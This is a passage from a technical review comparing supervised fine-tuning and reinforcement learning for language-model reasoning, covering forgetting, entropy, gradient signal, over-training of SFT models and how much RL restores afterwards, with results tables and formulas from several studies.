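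*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* finds, in its own model of training, that without a KL penalty the policy collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start. In the algebra example, this would leave only algebra, at a distance of 1.20 from the starting point instead of 0.69. RL still ends up at a method the base model favoured, whereas SFT moves the model toward the method in the examples, whether or not the base model favoured it.

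*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also finds that SFT on new examples alone eventually removes old behaviour, while RL barely disturbs it if the old and new behaviours are far enough apart. But in this analysis the RL target explicitly includes the old behaviour, while the basic SFT target doesn't. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT data shows the old behaviour, SFT retains that fraction of the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that such comparisons depend on the targets as well as the training objectives.

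Under Shenfeld and colleagues' argument, RL that follows SFT should stay near the SFT model even without a KL penalty, because that model is its starting policy. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that further RL on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 caused almost no loss of instruction following. This is consistent with RL staying close to its starting point, although the paper measured the loss by test scores rather than by distance from the starting model.

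### Where the changes occur

Meng and colleagues looked at where in an answer the changes occur. They gave Qwen2.5-32B and its fine-tuned versions the same partial answers to AIME problems and compared their next-token predictions. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that ranges from 0 to 0.69.

RL hardly changed most of the model's predictions. Divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 98% of token positions in a tightly constrained GRPO run, and at more than 83% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger changes and has no KL penalty. SFT for five epochs on 42,000 of R1's reasoning examples changed far more positions, throughout the answer. Where RL did change a prediction substantially, the new top token was usually among the base model's top three, while SFT more often promoted tokens that the base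 model had ranked lower.

The few changes RL made accounted for most of its benefit. Inserting about 38 tokens from the GRPO model into each of the base model's answers raised accuracy on AIME24 from 8.2% to more than 25%, about the same as the GRPO model's accuracy.

*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO and SFT on the same school mathematics problems. Both started from OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an openly documented model that already followed instructions. GRPO trained the model on its own solutions, while SFT trained it on R1's.

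| Test | Before training | GRPO, 1 epoch | SFT, 1 epoch | SFT, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 35% | 40% | 32% | 42% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80% | 78% | 73% | 56% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62% | 59% | 57% | 58% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 68% | 47% | 22% | 33% |

Three epochs of SFT gave the best result on MATH-500 but did much more damage than GRPO on GSM8K and IFEval. GRPO also lowered the model's IFEval score by 21 points. More SFT didn't always do more harm, since instruction following recovered somewhat between the first epoch and the third.

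In Rajani and colleagues' experiments, KL divergence from the starting model rose steeply early in SFT, then levelled off. During GRPO, it rose slowly and levelled off much lower. But the SFT runs used a learning rate (the size of each training step) about fifty times higher than GRPO's, and training became unstable when they tried raising GRPO's rate. Their comparison therefore uses settings that work for each method, but can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the learning rate. *RL's Razor* is more convincing on this point because it tried overlapping ranges of learning rates for SFT and RL.

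SFT also changed the weights more than RL did in both studies. Meng and colleagues found that SFT's relative change was 2.4 times as large as RL's in Qwen2.5-32B and 6.9 times as large in a smaller mathematics model. These weight changes are weaker evidence of forgetting than the output changes are, because weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' small experiment. Rajani and colleagues suspected that changes to the middle layers, which help to store facts, caused the loss of knowledge, but freezing parts of the model gave inconclusive results.

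### Which strategies survive on a new problem

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, from October 2026, offers a theorem about what happens to a model's strategies. It treats each answer as a choice of strategy from a fixed list, such as factoring or using a formula, followed by an attempt to carry it out. The model represents each problem as a list of numbers that training doesn't alter. For a new problem $x'$, let $c(x',x_i)$ be the overlap between its representation and that of training problem $x_i$. The theorem adds up the support each strategy gets from the training problems:

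$$S_{\text{RL}}(x') = \arg\max_z \sum_i c(x',x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[z \text{ is valid for } x_i]$$

$$S_{\text{SFT}}(x') = \arg\max_z \sum_i c(x',x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[z \text{ is the strategy demonstrated for } x_i]$$

After RL, the model uses only the strategies in $S_{\text{RL}}$, in the same proportions as the base model. After SFT, it uses only those in $S_{\text{SFT}}$. On the training problems, RL therefore keeps every valid strategy, while SFT keeps only the demonstrated one.

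RL can also lose valid strategies on a new problem. Suppose factoring and the formula both work on one training problem, and the formula and graphing both work on another. The expert factors the first and graphs the second. If a new problem overlaps equally with both training problems, RL keeps only the formula, because it worked on both, while SFT keeps factoring and graphing. SFT then does better than RL if the new problem needs factoring, and worse if it needs the formula.

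The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the training problems' representations don't overlap and that a linear rule can separate correct answers from wrong ones. It also assumes that training runs to convergence, with one demonstration per problem in SFT and a KL penalty in RL that shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Real training changes how a model represents problems and usually stops long before convergence.

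In the paper's experiments, RL narrowed the choice of strategies more than the phrase "keeps every valid strategy" suggests. A language model sorted 16 answers to each of 240 questions by strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 after RL, though some of the lost strategies may have been invalid. 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers, but RL may not have invented these strategies, because such a small sample can easily miss a rare one.

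The same experiments include a case where SFT generalised better than RL. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with SFT and with RL, and also ran RL on a mixture of mathematics and programming. SFT used solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Test | Base | SFT | RL, mathematics | RL, mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 46.2 |
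| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 36.7 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 |

The SFT model scored higher than both RL models on GPQA-Diamond, although none of them had trained on science questions. A strategy learned from a teacher's mathematics can apparently help in another subject. But the SFT model became much worse at programming and following instructions. It forgot more than the RL models did, but it had also learned far more mathematics and was trained with a learning rate fifty times higher, so the models weren't compared at equal performance.

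Some of the apparent forgetting may also be a failure to answer in the required format. On HaluEval, which asks for a yes or no, the SFT model scored zero. A model that had lost its knowledge but still answered yes or no would get some questions right by chance.

The effect of SFT also depended on the student. Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model trained on the same demonstrations, got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, while the Qwen model got worse on ten and better on four. The paper suggests that the Qwen teacher's strategies were closer to those the Qwen student already preferred, so copying them disrupted the student less. This is plausible, but Gemma had also already been instruction-trained and the Qwen student hadn't, so Gemma had more skills to lose. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment with digit labels is a cleaner test because only the labels changed, and the closest labels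 did cause the least forgetting.

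## Why RL learns less from an over-imitated model

RL can reinforce only the answers that a model samples. Suppose only one route solves a problem, and the model takes it in 20% of its attempts. A GRPO group of eight answers has an 83% chance ($1-0.8^8$) of including that route at least once. If SFT on another route cuts the 20% to 1%, as in the three-route example, the chance falls to 8%. The other 92% of groups contain only failures and give GRPO no signal. Restoring the 83% chance would take groups of 178 answers.

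Extra sampling can make up for this. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of training on 6,000 artificial problems, DAPO, which discards groups with equal rewards and samples new ones, learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many answers. Extra sampling can't help with a problem the model never solves, though. In Big-Math, 4.0% of the problems had no correct answer in 64 attempts.

### How hard RL pushes on a rare route

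RL would raise a rare route slowly even if it could average over every possible answer instead of a sample. If route $i$ has probability $p_i$ and reward $r_i$, the mean reward is $\bar{r} = \sum_i p_i r_i$. A small increase in the logit $z_j$ changes each $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_j)$, where the bracket is 1 for route $j$ itself and 0 for the others. The mean reward therefore changes at the rate

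$$\frac{\partial \bar{r}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_i r_i\, p_i\left(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_j\right) = p_j\,(r_j - \bar{r})$$

When only one route earns a reward of 1, $\bar{r}$ equals that route's probability. If that probability is 0.2, RL's push on the route's logit is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it is 0.01, the push is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. Over the same drop in probability, SFT's push on a demonstrated route rises from 0.80 to 0.99. An example of the missing route would therefore bring it back faster than reward alone. With a step size of one and exact averages, RL needs five updates to lift the working route from 20% to above half, and more than fifty if it starts from 1%.

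GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes up for some of this. In very large groups, the average push becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which falls only from 0.40 to 0.10. But in groups of eight, it falls from 0.34 to 0.026 by Bay and Yearick's formula, because most groups then contain only failures. They calculate that a problem with a 5% success rate needs groups of 69 answers to get 95% of the large-group push, compared with 11 for a problem with a 50% success rate.

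Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this result. For an input $x$ and answers of length $L$, the gradient of the expected reward $V$ obeys

$$\left\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\right\| \le 6L\,\gamma \cdot \mathrm{STD}\left[r(x,y)\right]^{2/3}$$

Here STD is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model's parameters affect its logits. If all the likely answers earn about the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when a much better answer exists. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't fix this because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a problem with a tiny gradient still contributes little to the update compared with the others.

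To rule out bad luck in sampling as the cause, Razin and colleagues built small classification tasks in which they could compute the exact gradient. RL still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on inputs with little reward variation, whereas SFT reached the maximum quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that RL's training time grows at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$, where STD is the standard deviation of the reward, but SFT's grows only as fast as $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$. One special case of their theorem is a model that is almost certain of its output. In 2023 they thought such near-certainty was unlikely to matter for language models except in extreme cases, but many epochs of SFT can produce such a case.

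### When SFT supplies the missing signal

The same arithmetic explains why SFT before RL often helps. If demonstrations raise the success rate on a problem from near zero to 0.3, 94% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures.

Razin and colleagues found a large effect of this kind on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about passages of text. Before tuning, the small model T5-base often continued the passage instead of answering the question, so nearly all its outputs earned the same low reward. RL alone reached a mean training reward of 0.10, while SFT followed by RL reached 0.54. None of the alternatives tried without SFT, which were higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and an entropy bonus, improved on plain RL.

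With 40% of the usual SFT steps, on only 1% of the labelled inputs, RL reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full SFT stage. The model mainly had to learn what the task was, and it could learn that from a few examples. Further epochs would have added little signal for RL while continuing to suppress behaviour the examples didn't show.

SFT can therefore help RL on some problems and hinder it on others within the same dataset, because it raises the success rate where the demonstrated route works and lowers it where only another route works. Confidence does damage on problems the model gets wrong, but not on those it gets right. A model with a 98% success rate gets all eight answers right in 85% of groups. RL learns nothing from those groups, but there is little left to learn on such problems.

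### Entropy and reward during RL

If RL depends on variety, a model's entropy might show how much RL can still improve it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a formula for this. During RL, a model's test score $R$ and its entropy $H$ followed

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The score rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of $b - a$ at zero entropy. Take $a = 20$ and $b = 70$ as an illustration. The formula gives a score of 33.6 at an entropy of 0.6, 47.9 at 0.1, and 50 at zero. A model that has got down to 0.1 can gain only 2.1 more points.

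Cui and colleagues ran three RL algorithms, with no KL penalty, on eleven models from four families. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual performance gain. They conclude that RL improves performance by using up entropy, and stalls when the entropy runs out.

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that raising the logit of a token with probability $p$ lowers the entropy $H$ if $p > e^{-H}$ and raises it if $p < e^{-H}$. If a model takes three routes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the threshold is about 0.36, so rewarding the first route lowers entropy and rewarding either of the others raises it. A full GRPO step has a slightly different threshold but gives the same result here. Entropy falls in practice because the model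 samples its likely answers most often, and so is mostly rewarded for those.

By this rule, RL can restore variety to an over-imitated model. If the model takes three routes with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, rewarding either rare route raises entropy. But each rare route appears in only 8% of groups, so RL rarely has the chance to reward it.

Cui and colleagues also tried to slow the loss of entropy by limiting updates on the tokens that reduce it most. Once entropy under plain GRPO had levelled off, entropy under their better method, KL-Cov, was more than ten times as high. In the results they published with verl, an open-source training library, KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

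Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that a model must lose entropy to perform better. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy dipped, recovered and then stayed near that value, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than in a run without the bonus. In that run, entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off.

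Jin and colleagues also found that entropy was a poor guide to performance on most tests. Its correlation with average accuracy during training was between −0.15 and +0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks, −0.89 on a programming benchmark, and +0.63 on the instruction-following test IFEval. Low entropy can be a sign that a model has stopped exploring, but Cui and colleagues' formula doesn't give a general limit on what RL can achieve.

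The formula is even less certain to work for comparing SFT models before RL. It describes how one model changes during an RL run without entropy control, and entropy alone doesn't show whether narrowing is useful or harmful.

### A model after 2 and 32 epochs of SFT

*When RL Fails after SFT* is the most direct test of whether too much SFT harms RL. Liu and colleagues studied whether long SFT reduces a language model's "plasticity", its ability to learn new tasks. The term comes from research on continual learning, where neural networks can gradually lose this ability as they train on one task after another.

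They used a four-billion-parameter model from Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), who trained more than 100 models from scratch for *EvoLM*. The model's training data is public and doesn't include the test problems, so higher scores can't come from recalling them. Qi and colleagues had already varied the length of SFT for a one-billion-parameter model. Its mathematics scores levelled off at around eight epochs, its scores on other kinds of reasoning peaked at two to four, and the gain from later RL shrank as SFT got longer. They attributed the shrinking gain to memorisation, which they said left RL little room to improve the model.

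Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model on 100,000 mathematics examples and compared the checkpoints after 2 and 32 epochs. Before RL, the two had almost the same accuracy on MATH-500, at 15.2% and 15.8%. But the training loss had fallen from 0.111 to 0.002, so the model had nearly memorised the examples, and its entropy had fallen from 0.184 to 0.024. Extra attempts also helped the later checkpoint less, as the gap between pass@k and pass@1 had shrunk from 15.3 to 11.2 points.

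Both checkpoints then went through the same GRPO training, with eight answers per problem. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. The overall gain weights the two averages equally. The last row shows a repaired version of the 32-epoch model.

| Model at the start of RL | Mathematics, before RL | Mathematics, after RL | Other tests, before RL | Other tests, after RL | Overall gain |
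|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs of SFT | 10.8 | 20.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 | +7.9 |
| 32 epochs of SFT | 11.8 | 17.5 | 8.3 | 12.2 | +4.9 |
| 32 epochs, repaired | 8.1 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 15.3 | +12.1 |

The 32-epoch model started RL ahead but finished behind. Qi and colleagues' explanation can't account for this on its own, because a model that only had less left to learn would have finished level or better. The 32-epoch model was rigid by the definition used here because it had lost alternatives and responded weakly to reward.

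However, RL improved the over-imitated model more than its drop in entropy would predict. In Cui and colleagues' formula, a model with entropy $H$ can still gain $a(e^H - 1)$. If $a$ is the same for both checkpoints, the 32-epoch model should have been able to gain only about an eighth as much as the 2-epoch model, but it actually gained 62% as much.

### Larger gradients, smaller changes

Liu and colleagues measured much larger gradients in the 32-epoch model than in the 2-epoch model throughout RL, yet the 32-epoch model's weights changed less and its reward improved less. From the argument about rare routes, we would expect an over-imitated model to have small gradients during RL.

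Razin and colleagues' bound allows for this, because it also contains $\gamma$, the sensitivity of the logits to the model's parameters. If long SFT makes the logits more sensitive, gradients can be large even when rewards barely vary. Liu and colleagues argue that the over-trained model sits in a "sharp" region, where small changes to the weights have large effects. As evidence, they report that SFT had moved a small share of the weights extremely far from their values in the base model, and that RL's changes were far too small to bring them back.

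The optimiser may explain why large gradients moved the weights so little. The training scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1. It also used AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so a large gradient doesn't necessarily produce a large step. The weights move further when the gradients keep pointing the same way, because gradients that change direction from batch to batch mostly cancel out. This explanation would fit the measurements, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it. They also didn't report how many groups had equal rewards, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the lost improvement came from missing signal and how much from the state of the weights.

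### Repairing the over-trained model

Liu and colleagues' repair, which they call Rejuvenation, happens between SFT and RL and needs no further training. The first step averages the over-trained model with its base, weight by weight:

$$\theta_{\text{fuse}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this undoes half of every change that SFT made. The second step goes after the neurons most responsible for the model's overconfidence:

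1. Run the base model and the over-trained model on the same example answers, and pick the positions where their entropies differ most.
2. At each of these positions, estimate how much every neuron adds to the logit of the token in the answer.
3. Select the 1% of neurons that add the most, and combine the selections from all positions.
4. In the averaged model, set the weights of the selected neurons back to their base values.

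The selected positions were mostly logical connectives rather than facts or calculations, which fits the earlier finding that uncertainty clusters at branching points in the reasoning. The selected neurons also overlapped heavily across problems, so the overconfidence seems to come from a stable part of the network. The procedure took about three minutes on one processor, but it requires a copy of the base model.

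The repaired model started RL with an overall score of 5.4, about half the over-trained model's, and finished at 17.5, compared with 14.9 for the over-trained model. The final scores are better evidence than the repaired model's 12.1-point gain, which is large partly because the repair had removed much of what SFT taught. A weaker model that was closer to the base learned more from the same RL, so the over-trained model's weights were part of the problem. Averaging reduces both distance from the base and overconfidence, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

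Most of the benefit came from averaging, which alone raised the final score from 14.9 to 17.0. Resetting 1% of the neurons added another 0.5 points, but this gain depended on the percentage chosen. Resetting 0.5% gave a final score of 16.7 and resetting 4% gave 15.6, both worse than no reset. Liu and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmarks as their main results, so the best setting's advantage may be partly due to chance.

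Stopping SFT after two epochs also led to a final score of 17.0, without rejuvenation and with a sixteenth as much SFT. Rejuvenation is therefore most useful when only an over-trained model is available. Rejuvenating the 2-epoch model raised the overall score from 17.0 to 17.6 but lowered the mathematics average from 20.0 to 18.9.

### How far the result reaches

Thirty-two epochs of SFT is far more than the roughly three that Qi and colleagues describe as the common choice. Liu and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant and turned off weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, so that the effects of over-training would show fully. Their experiment shows that SFT can make a model rigid, but not where between 2 and 32 epochs the harm begins.

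Some of the gains on the multiple-choice tests probably reflect better formatting rather than better reasoning. After RL, the 2-epoch model scored 13.2% on GPQA-Diamond and 22.9% on ARC-Challenge, where random guessing would score about 25%, and 6.2% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score a little over 10%. Since all three scores are below chance, its answers must often have been in a form that the grader couldn't parse. The mathematics results are more informative. On those tests, RL added 9.2 points to the 2-epoch model's score and 5.7 to the 32-epoch model's, and the repaired model finished slightly behind the 2-epoch one.

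Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B on τ-bench, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent, talking to a simulated customer and using tools. They trained Qwen3-8B only on the retail tasks. All scores below were measured after RL.

| Model at the start of RL | Retail | Airline | Three multiple-choice tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate SFT | 78.3 | 16.1 | 60.3 | 53.8 |
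| Excessive SFT | 70.3 | 19.9 | 59.9 | 52.5 |
| Excessive SFT, repaired | 77.0 | 17.5 | 60.5 | 53.9 |

Excessive SFT lowered the score on the retail tasks by eight points, and the repair recovered most of that loss. But the over-trained model did best on the airline tasks, and the multiple-choice averages hardly differ. The overall gap is only 1.3 points, so repeating the training might change it. The figures also don't include scores from before RL, so they can't show how much each model gained from it.

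SFT of more ordinary length can keep helping. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and its scores improved up to the fifth epoch. When they ran RL from several SFT models of different strength, the stronger ones stayed ahead, though the gap narrowed considerably. Their largest dataset had 2.2 million answers, with several for many of the problems, which should help preserve variety. They also set the RL sampling temperature to keep entropy, measured at that temperature, around 0.3. A confident model can therefore still explore if a higher sampling temperature makes up for its confidence, at least when the alternatives haven't become too rare.

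Harm from longer SFT does appear outside Liu and colleagues' extreme setting. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained models to answer health questions, with another language model scoring each answer against a list of criteria. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, longer SFT led to lower scores after RL on questions held out from training. The effect of having an SFT stage at all depended on the model:

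| Model | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.567 | 0.612 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.583 | 0.607 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.602 | 0.526 |

These models had already been instruction-trained, so they could answer the questions passably before SFT, and RL had answers to reward from the start. Doing SFT first still helped both Qwen models, but the Llama model ended up worse than it did with RL alone.

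*OPD Before RL* also compared SFT with a method in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities for each next token. For Qwen2.5-3B, the two methods produced similar scores before RL, but the SFT model had much lower entropy and gained less from RL. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that higher entropy may allow more exploration, but caution that entropy alone doesn't explain the difference.

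## What RL restores after SFT, and what it does not

When SFT has made a model worse at something, RL might have to reverse that damage before it can teach the model anything new. The usual evidence for such a reversal is that scores on unfamiliar tasks fall during SFT and rise again during RL. But this recovery doesn't prove that RL reversed what SFT did, because RL can restore the same score by changing the model in a different way.

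### A card game with changed rules

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* tracked such a fall and rise in a card game. The player gets four cards and must use each number once in a formula that equals 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test differs from training by stating that they count as 11, 12 and 13. For a 1, a 3, a king and a 6, a correct answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) under the training rule and 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 under the test rule.

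The researchers fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and ran RL from many of its checkpoints, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm on which GRPO is based. By checkpoint 50, the model had learned the answer format. Its accuracy under the new rule peaked around checkpoint 140 and then fell, although its loss on unseen old-rule puzzles kept improving. Developers who watch only that loss would miss the decline. RL recovered some of the lost accuracy only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, and accuracy never passed the earlier peak.

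An earlier paper on the same experiment, Jin, Lv and colleagues' *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), gives exact accuracies under the new rule:

| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

The test had 234 puzzles, so Llama went from solving 41 to 21, then back up to 36. Qwen lost and regained only six puzzles, which could be chance. The finding that RL never beats the SFT peak is also uncertain, because the researchers picked the best SFT checkpoint by its score on this same test. That score probably includes some luck, and Llama finished only five puzzles below it.

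A second set of runs, with Qwen and GRPO, gives a fuller picture. These are some of its sixteen starting points:

| SFT checkpoint | Old rule, before RL | New rule, before RL | New rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| 300 | 32.1% | 17.5% | 13.3% |
| 500 | 32.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| 800 | 46.6% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| 1,100 | 57.3% | 13.7% | 16.2% |
| 1,200 | 61.1% | 17.5% | 12.0% |
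| 1,500 | 61.1% | 14.1% | 7.7% |

Most of these changes involve only a few puzzles, but they follow a pattern. RL raised new-rule accuracy when it started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it when it started from any of the five later ones. At checkpoint 1,500, it also raised old-rule accuracy from 61.1% to 67.5%, so it continued the specialisation that SFT had begun.

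The paper attributes the limits of recovery to PPO's need for a balance of successes and failures. Llama solved roughly 40% to 80% of old-rule puzzles at the checkpoints from which it recovered. The Qwen runs don't fit this range. RL helped between checkpoints 400 and 700, where Qwen solved only 32% to 35% of old-rule puzzles, and hurt from 1,200 onwards, where it solved more than 60%. A simpler explanation for the lower limit may be that an early checkpoint has lost little for RL to restore.

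In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested what SFT removes in this game by showing models the new rule but grading their answers by the old one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did about as well as on ordinary puzzles, so it could still do the arithmetic but had stopped taking account of the stated rule, which had never varied in training. When the training examples used many different values for the face cards, SFT alone generalised well to new values.

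This makes the recovery harder to explain. RL also trained on the old rule, so its rewards didn't directly encourage the model to follow the stated rule again. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* points out that many puzzles have several correct formulas, and that RL rewards all of them, not only those in the data. That could make the model's arithmetic more flexible, but it doesn't explain why the model would become more responsive to the stated rule.

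### Did RL turn the weights back?

The same paper looked for the forgetting in the model's weight matrices. Any matrix $W$ can be written as

$$W = U\,\Sigma\,V^{\top}$$

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are input directions, the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ (the singular values) are the amounts by which the matrix stretches them, and the columns of $U$ are the resulting output directions. Both SFT and RL mainly rotated these directions and left the singular values almost unchanged, with differences of at most about 0.005.

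The researchers then replaced the final SFT model's singular values with those of the best SFT checkpoint, and almost nothing changed. When they replaced its directions instead, Llama regained accuracy under the new rule, but Qwen's accuracy under that rule changed little. The first ten and last five layers mattered most for Llama.

These swaps are weaker evidence for a rotation mechanism than they seem. If the singular values barely differ between two checkpoints, nearly all of the difference between their weights is in the directions. Swapping the old directions back in almost restores the old weights, so the old behaviour should return regardless of what caused the forgetting. The swaps do help locate the forgetting within the network.

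Preventing the rotation during SFT is a better test, and the researchers did this in the card game by blocking updates along the leading directions. At checkpoint 800, new-rule accuracy was 11.5% with this protection and 6.0% without it, and old-rule accuracy was also slightly higher with it. By checkpoint 1,200, however, new-rule accuracy had fallen even with protection, to 7.7%, compared with 4.7% without it.

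*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a penalty with a similar purpose when fine-tuning models on mathematics. Ordinary SFT lowered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's average on six tests outside mathematics from 47.3 to 41.1, while SFT with the penalty lowered it to 42.8. Rotation of the leading directions therefore seems to explain only part of the forgetting.

RL doesn't seem to rotate the weights back, either. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* measured the angles between the base model's weight directions and those of the later models, and the curves for the SFT model and the RL model overlapped. The RL model's internal representations were slightly farther from those of the best SFT checkpoint than the SFT model's were. Yet Llama got worse under both rules when the researchers reversed RL's rotations, so RL's changes improved the model without returning it to its earlier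 state. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that RL's weight changes were too small to reverse those of long SFT.

### Which skills come back

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* also tested ordinary benchmarks, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with SFT on Open-R1, a collection of mathematical reasoning examples, and then with DAPO on other mathematics problems. The "peak" in this experiment was the model before SFT, which averaged 55.3 on six tests outside mathematics. The average fell to 51.1 during SFT and rose to 54.6 after RL.

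*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports results for the same models, averaged over four answers per question instead of one:

| Test | Before SFT | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8 | 35.7 | 37.4 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level, many subjects) | 25.6 | 28.5 | 32.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 62.5 | 64.6 | 71.1 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 66.4 | 62.4 | 65.4 |
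| Safety | 73.0 | 70.3 | 71.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2 | 54.5 | 52.8 |
| Average | 54.1 | 52.7 | 55.1 |

By this measure, the model finished above its starting point, so whether RL can surpass the earlier peak depends partly on how the model is scored. RL restored most of the lost truthfulness and about half of the lost safety score, but it did not improve instruction following, which had suffered most. Much of the rise in the average came instead from the first three tests, on which SFT had done no harm.

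The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 47.3 to 41.1 after SFT, and RL raised it to 44.0, recovering about half of the loss. Its recovery also depended on how long SFT had lasted. On the average of four tests, RL added 2.2 points when it started from checkpoint 600, 1.2 from checkpoint 1,400 and almost nothing from checkpoint 1,800. Starting from checkpoint 2,400, RL lowered the average by 2.0 points.

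*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found that RL did not fully undo the damage from SFT. It trained models on a task about their own behaviour and then tested them on other tasks of this kind. For a Llama model, every recipe that included SFT, even with RL afterwards, ended below the untrained model, while every recipe that used only RL ended above it. For Qwen3-8B, RL repaired most of the damage from SFT but didn't reach the level of RL alone. The paper attributes the damage to SFT fixing the format of the model's answers, which left it unable to produce the varied formats that the other tasks required.

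The content of the SFT examples may determine how much RL can do afterwards. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments on artificial reasoning tasks in which RL generalised to new tasks if SFT had taught the individual skills, but generalised poorly if SFT had taught complete reasoning traces.

### Wrong reasoning that RL replaced

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* tests what RL can undo under harsher conditions, because its SFT stage taught the model mistakes. The researchers studied wrong answers from OLMo-2-1B, a small open base model, and identified six kinds of error, including miscalculations, invented numbers and forgotten steps. They then used a program to insert such errors into the GSM8K solutions and carry the wrong numbers through to the end.

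The 360 corrupted datasets differed in the kind of error, whether it was in the first or the last equation, and the share of examples affected, from 10% to 100%. In some datasets the reasoning was wrong but the final answer was right, in others the reverse, and in others both were wrong. There was also one clean dataset. The model trained for four epochs on each dataset and then went through the same GRPO training on clean problems. The main score was pass@2.

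After SFT, accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean data to an average of 13.8% when every example was corrupt. After RL, the average was about 60% at every level of corruption. The worst corrupted dataset left the model with almost zero accuracy after SFT, 43.57 points below the model trained on clean data, but after RL no corrupted dataset left a gap of more than 1.83 points.

The length of the training probably helped RL start from almost zero, even though so few groups of answers contained a success. A pass@2 of 0.04% means that about one answer in 5,000 is correct. Over 40,000 steps with eight answers each, the model would produce around 60 correct answers even if it never improved. A lone success in a group of eight also gets a large advantage, +2.65, so each one can make the next more likely.

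RL therefore erased nearly all of the differences between the datasets, but another set of runs shows that some effects of training on them remained. These runs began with tiny "form-only" datasets, in which each example was a single sum of two random numbers in the required format.

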